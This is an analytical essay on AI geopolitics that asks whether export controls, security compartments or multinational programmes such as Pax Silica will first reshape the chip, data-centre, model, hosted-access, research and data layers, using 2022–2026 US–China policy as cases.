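# Which Comes First for AI and Information Infrastructure: Splits Between States, Splits Within States, or Joint Programmes

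## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) developed as an international business. The companies that build the strongest models recruit researchers from many countries, run their software on chips made in East Asia and sell access almost everywhere. The data centres, cables and data stores that support AI, together called information infrastructure, also span borders. Governments now see AI as a matter of national security and are deciding who gets access to it.

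Suppose an AI laboratory in California employs many foreign researchers, uses chips from Taiwan, has customers on every continent, and has one team working under contract to the defence department. The US government might forbid the laboratory to serve foreigners or to employ them on its best models, which would be a split between states. It might instead leave the foreigners alone and separate the defence team, so that colleagues in the same building no longer know what the team does. That would be a split within a state. Or several allied governments might decide that the work has become too expensive or too dangerous for one country and offer to run it together. Such a joint programme would create new ties instead of cutting existing ones. The question is which of these three outcomes comes first.

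### The layers of an AI programme

A programme is the people, computers, models and rules through which a state or its companies develop a technology. It has several layers, and a tie between countries can break in one layer but hold in another. For example, a country may buy American chips but have no access to the best American model. The number of layers is partly a matter of choice. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which compares China with a US-led group of economies, uses eight, while *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) uses fourteen, containing 137 elements. Six are enough to examine whether splits between states, splits within states or joint programmes come first: minerals and chips, data centres, model weights, hosted access, research knowledge, and data and networks.

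China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials, by Rhodium Group's count, but the United States and its partners lead in chips. American firms such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The US International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing above 90 per cent. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, ranked third in the world in the second quarter of 2026 with 5.4 per cent of the market, Focus Taiwan reported, but that share includes many older and simpler chips. Rhodium Group finds that TSMC's capacity for chips finer than the 7-nanometre class is more than eleven times the 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei together. Two South Korean firms and one American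 firm supply the fast memory that AI chips need. The US advantage in chips therefore depends mostly on its partners, and Washington needs Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate if it wants to cut off a rival's chip supply.

American companies lead in data centres in their own right. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips, which by another Epoch AI estimate may make up about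 a third of all the computing power in China. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, own very little of the computing power they use and rent from the cloud companies, so even within one country an AI laboratory and the machines it uses usually belong to different firms.

A company from one country can also own a position in the AI supply chain that is located in another. Liu and Turobov found that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions while Swiss territory hosts just one, and that Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnam hosts four. In such cases, two governments may each have some control over the same tie.

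Training uses chips and data to produce model weights, the numbers a model learns. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer may publish the weights, or keep them and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model over a network while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off a hosted customer within hours, but nobody can recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them.

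At the end of 2026 the frontier models, the most capable in existence, are American and mostly hosted, and the best models with published ("open") weights are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January. Both measures probably understate the lead because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may reach a given score in private long before they release anything.

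Chinese developers release their model weights as a matter of strategy. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that most Chinese laboratories do this, and that developers had built over 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This affects the question of order because a state that loses hosted access to the most advanced American models can fall back on a Chinese model a few months older, provided it has the chips to run it and does not object to its origin.

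Research knowledge spreads through people and publications. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models in 2025 against 30 Chinese ones, while China leads in AI publications and citations. More AI researchers live in the United States than in any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the latest year alone. Companies have also become less willing to tell outsiders how they work. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, 80 were released without training code.

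The last layer, data and networks, covers mobile networks, undersea cables and the rules on where data may be stored. Governments write a good deal about data. In the 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov reviewed, about a third of all references were to just four of the 137 elements, two of which were the hosting and governance of data and the possession of domestic datasets. A third of the elements were never mentioned. One likely reason for the attention to data is that any government can pass a law about data on its own soil, whereas very few can build a chip factory.

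AI sovereignty usually means a state's ability to build, run or govern the AI it relies on without another state's permission. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) treat it as a matter of degree in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* and conclude that almost no country can control every layer of the AI stack. Rhodium Group sees a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency only for China. If they are right, a complete break between states this decade would be ruinous for nearly any state that attempted it, and any early split will probably affect only one or two layers.

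### Clearance, need-to-know and the price of secrecy

The locked door in the California laboratory follows an old security practice. A security clearance is a government's decision that it may trust a particular person with secrets up to a certain level; in the United States the ordinary levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Before granting one, investigators look into the person's criminal record, debts, foreign relatives and contacts. A clearance alone does not give its holder access to secrets. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that the job requires the particular piece of information. For the most sensitive work, officials also keep a list of names, and people who are not on it may not even learn that the project exists. This creates a compartment, a part of a programme whose knowledge or equipment is closed to people in the other parts.

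With rare exceptions, the US government grants security clearances only to its own citizens. The laboratory's seemingly domestic defence contract therefore divides its staff by citizenship once the secret work begins. A split within a state can contain a small split between states, which makes it harder to say which came first.

Compartments limit damage because a spy, or a bribed or careless employee, can give away only what that person has seen. For AI the obvious target is the weights, since a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company then met even the third of the five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal insider.

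The drawback is that people who could help each other never meet, and sometimes they do the same work twice. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. American academics, unaware of this, invented it again from 1976 onwards, and the British government acknowledged the earlier work only in 1997. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, lists duplication among the inefficiencies that open publication of AI research would reduce.

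Missed errors can be worse. During the Second World War, the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, but most of the staff did not know what it was for. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, he saw workers moving large tanks of uranium solution. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start with far less uranium in solution than in dry metal. The people who knew the danger were in a different compartment from those handling the tanks. Los Alamos then sent Richard Feynman to check the plant, and he told the story in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. An AI programme could go wrong similarly if the team that discovers a fault in a model's behaviour is not allowed to tell the team about to deploy it.

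Bostrom's main worry about openness is that when developers can all read each other's results, none gets far ahead. A developer with rivals close behind has less room for safety measures that take time or reduce performance. On that argument, secrecy could make AI development safer if it protects a leader who uses the lead to be careful, but secrecy rules can't ensure that the leader will do so.

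### Export control

An export control is a law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to foreigners. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. Under US law, an engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California has exported it to that colleague's country. American controls on China cover advanced AI chips, the machines for making them and the use of factories such as TSMC's, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). However, a rule of January 2026 lets officials approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, and the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that up to a million chips could be sold under it. Chinese customers are also generally allowed to rent chips located in other countries, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026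 the US government extended export controls to AI models, barring foreign nationals from two of them.

Export controls can also make the targeted state more secretive. SCSP, an American policy group, reports that since the chip controls of 2022 China has treated information about its technical progress in the field as a state secret. The timing does not prove that the controls caused this, but a state trying to replace foreign suppliers has reason to hide its progress.

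### Why the order matters

States may well end up with all three outcomes at once, but the order matters because an early division settles things that any later agreement has to work around.

Whether a split between states comes before a joint programme affects who can join the programme. Belfield sketches a joint frontier project of the United States and its allies, together with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Access to advanced chips would draw states in. The offer works because so few companies can supply them. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers. But the offer works only on states that still need the chips, and a state that loses access early has years to build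 a substitute. China is trying to do so. According to Rhodium Group, sales in China by its five largest domestic makers of chip machinery have lately grown at about 36 per cent a year, while those of the five leading foreign makers have shrunk by about 3 per cent. The substitute is still a long way off, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so for now the offer would still be worth something to Beijing.

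Its value depends on how far computing power decides who leads, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chinese laboratories stay within three or four months of the frontier with a small fraction of the world's chips. Rhodium Group attributes this to clever algorithms, smuggling and loopholes, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. All but the first depend on contact with the American programme, so a thorough split might widen the gap. If algorithms matter most, though, chips would secure less cooperation than Belfield hopes, and he says his proposals would then lose much of their motive.

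An early split also affects who can inspect whom. In Belfield's scheme, governments first make their own companies report large training runs and data centres. An international agency then checks that these national systems work, and a register of advanced chips helps it track where the chips have gone. Security compartments within a state hinder the reporting, because a government that has restricted its best AI work to people with clearances is unlikely to show it to foreign officials who cannot get one. A split between states undermines the register, because inspectors can trace chips from a single Taiwanese manufacturer far more easily than chips that were smuggled or made by a separate Chinese industry.

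The order can also affect the number of rivals. A joint programme formed early might absorb several national efforts before governments become unwilling to give them up. A split can add rivals, sometimes through one person. In 1950 the US authorities withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom they suspected of communist ties. They kept him in the country under restrictions for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

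## What counts as a split, and when it has happened

Nobody can say which outcome came first until people agree on what each one looks like. Buckridge, who writes about internet policy, found that arguments about "internet fragmentation" stall because people try to discuss how to avoid it before settling what they want to avoid. Arguments about AI have the same problem. Writers use "fragmentation" for a ban on chip exports, a European rule that American companies dislike and a language model that Catalonia launched, and these have little in common.

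*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwachter, 2016), a World Economic Forum paper, describes an unfragmented internet as one on which every device can exchange data with any other device willing to receive it. Blocking an exchange between two willing parties fragments the internet. Differences of language and culture do not, and the paper leaves it to lawyers to decide whether differences between national legal systems do.

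The same approach works for AI. A split requires something that breaks an existing tie or blocks one that people on both sides wanted. Switching to a supplier because it is cheaper is not a split, and neither is a developer's refusal to show rivals the model weights it has always kept secret.

### Four tests

We can identify a split by asking where the line runs, which layer it cuts, how much still crosses it, and how hard it would be to reverse. The order that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a useful test case for all four questions.

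According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It therefore divided staff within American offices, but it was still a split between states because nationality decided who was excluded. A split is between states if an excluded person would need a different nationality to regain access, and within a state if they would need a different job, employer, home region or security clearance. A sealed American project that requires both citizenship and a clearance is a split of both kinds.

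A government order can cut off more people than it targets. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that Anthropic switched off both models for every customer and did not try to sort customers by nationality. The order only separated foreigners from Americans, so the Americans' loss of access was a side effect and not a split within the United States.

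The order cut hosted access to two models. Anthropic's other models stayed available abroad, and the order did not affect chips. A claim that two countries have split is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer, and combining the layers into one score hides too much. *Sovereign AI* (2025), for example, builds an index as a weighted sum of four pillars, so a country that is strong in data and weak elsewhere can score the same as one that is weak in data and strong elsewhere. Losses can also spread upward. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that a weakness at a low layer limits control over every layer above it, however good those layers are. A cut in chips can therefore cause a shortage of data centres and later of models, whereas a cut in hosted access does not affect the excluded country's chips or data centres.

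Drake (2017), in *Framing Conversation*, warned against treating fragmentation as all or nothing. China, for example, still obtains American chips through licences, rentals and smuggling. Legal traffic shows how strict the restrictions are, and total traffic shows what the other side lacks. When the two differ, total traffic is the better guide to whether a split has happened, because a model trained on smuggled chips works as well as one trained on legal chips.

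The Commerce Department quickly reversed course, dropping the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return the next day, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported. Drake expected government measures to be very difficult to roll back, but he was thinking of measures such as laws that force companies to keep data in the country. Hosted access is easier to restore because nothing physical has changed, whereas a chip factory that a country builds to replace imports will not close when the imports resume.

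Confidence may take longer to recover than access. On 17 June, while the models were still off, Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), reports that foreign reactions centred on the fear that Washington had a "kill switch" over the models. This is the judgement of one group of experts, made during the episode, but a customer who builds a substitute after a cut-off may never return. The test for a split should therefore be whether the tie recovers, not only whether the rule lapses.

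### Compartments along borders and across them

"Transnational compartmentalisation" can mean two nearly opposite things: a world in which each country's programme is a compartment closed to the others, or a compartment with members from several countries. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand works in the second way. A British analyst may share a report with an American counterpart but have to hide it from a British colleague. BigDATAwire's *The Pain of Watching AI Become A Pawn in the Geopolitical Fray* (2018) raised both possibilities when it warned that AI might break up along national lines or along alliances such as NATO.

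The two meanings give different answers about which comes first. Compartments that follow borders are splits between states. A compartment that spans borders is a multinational arrangement for its members and also a split within each member state, between the insiders and everyone else. The phrase is most useful for compartments that span borders, since "split between states" already describes those that follow them.

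### What resembles a split

Most of the confusion about what counts as a split comes from differing regulation. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* uses "fragmentation" for the incompatible rules of the European Union, China, American states and dozens of other governments. For *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) collected official texts from 2023 to 2025 and mapped which terms occur near each other. The term most closely linked to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones, where a single word covers both safety and security. They conclude that the three govern different things under the same name. They studied documents, not how regulators act, and their American texts include an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. If they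 are right, governments will find it harder to write common rules for a joint programme, but a developer can still obey three sets of rules and sell in all three markets. Regulation becomes a split when a supplier who is willing to comply is still shut out of a market.

Trade decoupling is a general fall in commerce between economies. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, rightly distinguishes it from diverging AI laws and from AI sovereignty. Tariffs could halve trade between two countries without affecting any AI model or researcher, while the June order would barely have shown in trade statistics. Falling sales within the AI supply chain are not always evidence of a split either. Foreign makers of chip machinery are losing ground in China, but this is a split only to the extent that export rules or instructions from Beijing cause it. If buyers switch because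 a Chinese machine has become the better purchase, that is ordinary competition. Often both causes are at work, and sales figures alone cannot separate them.

AI sovereignty concerns what a state could do without another's permission, whereas a split happens when somebody cuts a tie. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* notes that some people use "sovereignty" to mean self-sufficiency, which it regards as practically impossible, while others mean control over parts of the supply chain and continued access to the rest. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty" for the range between self-reliance and dependence, where a state controls some layers and depends on foreigners for others. India, in its account, builds its own language models and datasets but relies on American cloud companies and chips. Singapore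 has open models for Southeast Asian languages and uses both American and Chinese clouds.

Neither country cut ties to get there, and some sovereignty projects create new ones. CSET describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI sells governments systems that run on machines inside their own countries. The buyers control where the systems run but still depend on Chinese technology. American offers are similar. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), from the Washington research group CNAS, observes that partners decide how a system is configured and what rules govern its use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud services stay under American control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of Nvidia's blog posts on "sovereign AI", cites research that lists the company among the term's earliest promoters. Announcing a sovereign AI project therefore often means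 announcing a purchase from abroad. The project may still make a later split more likely, because losing a supplier does less harm to a country with a fallback.

Fragmentation happens when one programme breaks up, whereas plurality means that several programmes exist side by side. Competition among firms resembles a split within a state, but it is plurality, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were never a single American programme. New regional projects also add to the number of programmes without fragmenting one. CNAS (2026) counted six in the first half of the year, in five regions including Bavaria, Tamil Nadu and the South Korean city of Ulsan. In the regional case, fragmentation would require a region to leave a national programme or lose its place in one.

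Research is a less clear case because companies once shared much of it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld nearly everything about how it had built the model, citing competition and safety. American and foreign rivals alike lost information they were used to getting, so this was a small split within the United States in the research layer.

### Four hard cases

In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later it signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* counts it as the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in both. Qatar may be a second, since it joined Pax Silica in January and The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*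 (2026) lists it among the countries that signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

Kazakhstan's actual supplies are more informative than its memberships. RUSI reports that both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, that its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights published by Meta, and that Chinese suppliers provide parts of several layers. The first supercomputer started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The wait showed that the United States controlled the tie, but the chips arrived, so this was not a split. Neither group is yet a full bloc where Kazakhstan is concerned, because a bloc excludes outsiders and neither has excluded a member of the other.

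The United States may end this arrangement. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026) reports that the State Department has said countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. If the United States refused Kazakhstan's next chip licence for that reason, a split in the chip layer would date from the refusal, not from either signing ceremony.

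**A European model on American chips.** The French company Mistral AI develops its own models and is building data centres in Europe with Nvidia and European partners. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three questions whose answers can differ widely: where the machines stand, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies made the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of cloud data-centre clusters that found AI chips in 33 countries. A list of the countries whose companies designed those chips would be far shorter, since most leading designs are American.

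Mistral's models give Europe another option in the model layer, while its chip purchases strengthen Europe's tie to the United States in the chip layer. Neither layer has split. If Washington blocked chip sales to France, a split between states would begin that day, even though Mistral could keep using the chips it already had and its customers might notice nothing for a year or two.

A bloc that shares among its members and excludes others is both a joint programme and a split between states. The joint programme is best dated from the day members first obtain something through the bloc, and the split from the day outsiders first lose something because of it. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026) describes preferred access to advanced chips and frontier systems for members, as part of an American aim to stay about 18 months ahead of rivals. China had already lost access to many of those chips under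 the controls of 2022, so Pax Silica did not cause that split. It would cause a new one if a neutral country that used to buy freely had to wait behind the members.

California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It is regulation rather than a split, because models, chips and researchers still cross the state's border as before. It could lead to a split if a company withdrew a model from California to escape such a law, since Californians would then lose hosted access that other Americans kept.

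### Events that would settle the matter

Each outcome can be defined loosely or strictly. A split can mean that somebody loses access in a layer for any length of time or, more strictly, that most of what used to pass stops for at least a year. A year is arbitrary, but it is long enough to exclude a brief freeze and short enough to observe. A multinational arrangement can mean a signed standing agreement or, more strictly, one under which members supply, inspect or run something together.

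Even in the loose version, a published rule does not count as a split until it affects somebody. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the strongest closed models. It abandoned the rule in May, days before companies had to comply, and nobody lost access to a model because of it.

| Layer | Version | Split between states | Split within a state | Multinational arrangement |
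|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals and chips | Loose | A government refuses one country a licence for one type of AI chip | A government makes chipmakers serve its chosen laboratory first, and others lose deliveries | Several states sign a supply agreement |
| | Strict | Deliveries to that country, smuggled chips included, stay below half their earlier level for a year | Laboratories outside the chosen group get almost no leading chips for a year | Members deliver to one another under binding quotas |
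| Data centres | Loose | One country stops another's companies from renting some of its machines | A defence team moves to machines that its former colleagues cannot use | Several states agree to pay for a shared centre |
| | Strict | Companies in the two countries rent almost nothing from each other for a year | Most of a country's frontier computing stays behind a security barrier for a year | Members train models at the shared centre |
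| Model weights | Loose | A government stops a developer from sending one model's weights to one country | A laboratory makes a version for one agency and closes it to its other staff | Several states agree to test one another's models |
| | Strict | No new frontier weights, published or licensed, pass between the two countries for a year | The state takes over a frontier model and uncleared staff lose it for a year | Several states hold the same frontier weights, or must all consent to their use |
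| Hosted access | Loose | Users in one country lose one foreign model | An agency bars a domestic supplier it used before | A supplier state promises its allies continued access |
| | Strict | Those users lose all of the other country's frontier models for a year | One region or branch of government loses all the frontier models that others can use, for a year | The supplier keeps serving a member during a dispute, as a treaty requires |
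| Research knowledge | Loose | A laboratory removes one nationality from a project | One team may no longer discuss its work with colleagues | Several states fund exchanges of researchers |
| | Strict | Laboratories in the two countries stop hiring and publishing across the border for a year | Clearance rules cover frontier research at all leading laboratories for a year | Researchers from several states build one frontier model with equal access |
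| Data and networks | Loose | A law stops one class of data from leaving the country | One agency stops sharing a dataset with another | Several states agree on rules for moving data |
| | Strict | Most traffic between the two countries stops for a year | One region's network stays cut off from the rest for a year | Members pool data and train on it together |

### How the version changes the order

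Hosted access in the United States is the clearest example. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic, until then one of its suppliers, a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' report on the June order, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). If the label cost any part of the department its access to Anthropic's models, then on the loose version, counting only acts of government, the split within the state came first by three months. If companies' own decisions also count, the split between states came first by well over a year, because OpenAI began blocking developers in China in July 2024. On the strict version neither split has happened, because the June order lasted less than three weeks and the March label could not meet the one-year condition before March 2027.

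The answer is different for other layers. In chips, the American controls of 2022 came three years before the first Pax Silica summit in December 2025, so on the loose version a split between states preceded that arrangement. Whether the split also meets the strict version depends on how many chips China obtains through licences and smuggling. In data centres, a joint project arguably came first. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland funded jointly by a European Union body and a group of European countries, opened in June 2022, four months before the broad American chip controls. Researchers from member countries have trained language models on it, so it passes the strict test for a multinational arrangement, though its chips are American and the models are far from the frontier. If the test required a joint frontier model, no existing programme would pass.

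A version can also be so loose that the question becomes uninteresting. Defence ministries ran secret AI projects long before anyone restricted the export of an AI model, so if those projects count as a split within a state, that kind of split came first. Drake faced the same problem with the internet, which had always been fragmented to some degree. He proposed asking whether fragmentation would grow in a way that became much more problematic for a much wider range of uses and users. For AI, the equivalent question is which outcome will first meet the strict version in chips, model weights or hosted access, the layers that the use of frontier models most directly depends on.

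## The argument that states will split first

Four premises support the view that AI will split along national borders before it splits anywhere else. Governments already have legal tools that act at a border. The rivalry between the United States and China gives them a motive to use them. The tools are effective because AI depends on a few suppliers that buyers cannot easily replace. Governments have no equally strong tool or motive for dividing their own country's programme.

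In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how such a break happens. International networks grow around a few hubs, because newcomers usually connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

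A state can use its authority over a hub only if its own laws and institutions allow it. Farrell and Newman argued that the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but had little legal means of cutting countries off. For advanced chips, it has both the authority and the legal means. American firms design most of the leading chips, the factories that make them depend on American technology, and Congress has given the Commerce Department wide power over exports. Using that power weakens it, however, because countries that lose access start looking for a way around the hub.

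A split between states is more likely to come early because one government can act alone. It can write a licence requirement in months, whereas a joint programme needs several governments to agree on money, control and secrets.

### Legal tools at the border

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. The bureau, which runs American export controls, was responding partly to Nvidia, which had begun selling chips to China that fell just below the thresholds. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) made further changes. A foreign direct product rule covers goods that a factory abroad makes with American technology, so a company that has never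 shipped anything from the United States may still need US permission to sell to China.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office in January 2025, would have gone much further. It would have controlled exports of model weights, required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, and sorted countries into tiers with different treatment. Had it taken effect, the United States would have divided its own partners in their access to both model weights and chips. The Trump administration judged the drawbacks too great and dropped the rule, complaining that it demoted dozens of friendly countries to a second tier.

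The present rules date from 19 November 2026 and respond to a practice that grew after 2023, in which Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips rented time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

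Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the licensing dispute, has about 15,800 units, so some 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train leading models on many thousands of chips, so the rule covers almost any serious training run. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must assume that a licence is necessary. Chip sellers therefore have to find out who rents computing power in places such as Johor or São Paulo, and the information they gather (the panopticon effect) helps to restrict access to chips (the chokepoint effect).

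The same rule that made it harder to rent chips also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from US regulations, including its standing control on the export of model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out.

The government has firmer legal authority to restrict chip exports than chip rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note, says that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export. The bureau had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now maintains that its 2023 rule had already made these rentals illegal, a position that the National Law Review treats with open amusement. A court could disagree with the bureau. The government also seems to have been divided, since the announcement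 credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although export controls are the Commerce Department's job.

China has similar tools. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets. China also leads in refining, which gives it a hub early in the supply chain.

### Rivalry, and the money that pulls the other way

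John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying, "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Three days later, another Republican chairman published licensing records that are hard to reconcile with that statement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that officials had approved more than 879,000.

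The approvals followed a change of policy in December 2025, when President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China with a 25 per cent fee for the US government. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for such sales. Conditions in the Federal Register limited each seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 approved chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that the Pentagon regards as linked to the Chinese military.

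Rivalry is therefore a motive, but not the only one. Nvidia wants the revenue, the Treasury would collect a share, and supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who keep using American chips will stay dependent on them. Farrell and Newman's account contains the same tension, because a hub is most useful to its owner while others still use it.

Allowing chip sales to China again did not restore them, though. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said that it has stopped them. Beijing was also reluctant. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. When two governments both distrust a trade tie,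 either can block it even after the other allows it again.

Few other governments share the motive. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) examines AI nationalism, meaning policies that favour a country's own AI industry at the expense of others. She calls the United States an extreme example because it limits China's access to chips, data and capital, but finds that most countries have adopted no such policies. Those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI. The argument therefore applies only to a small group of states, but they have the most technology to withhold.

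### How much leaks past the choke points

After four years of chip controls, Chinese developers are still only three or four months behind the American frontier, which seems to seriously weaken the claim that choke points make such tools effective. Part of the explanation is that the controls were porous. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China.

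Chinese buyers have probably received more computing power under the controls than before them, because the whole industry was so much smaller in 2022. If so, the United States and China have not split on the strict test for chips. But a fixed baseline understates the break in a market that grows this fast. Sellers sought permission for 3.4 million chips, mostly within six months, and delivered very few of them. The difference is a fair measure of the trade that willing parties could not complete.

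The rule on remote access may have a greater effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026; "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's term for AI) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. One source said the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. These are early reports, some from anonymous sources, and operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, which the bureau may grant.

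Knowledge crosses borders more easily than chips do. Distillation lets a developer train on an American model's outputs without having its weights. In a paper of November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters reported this example in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company records and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industry. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips because one expensive query to an American model yields a training example they can reuse.

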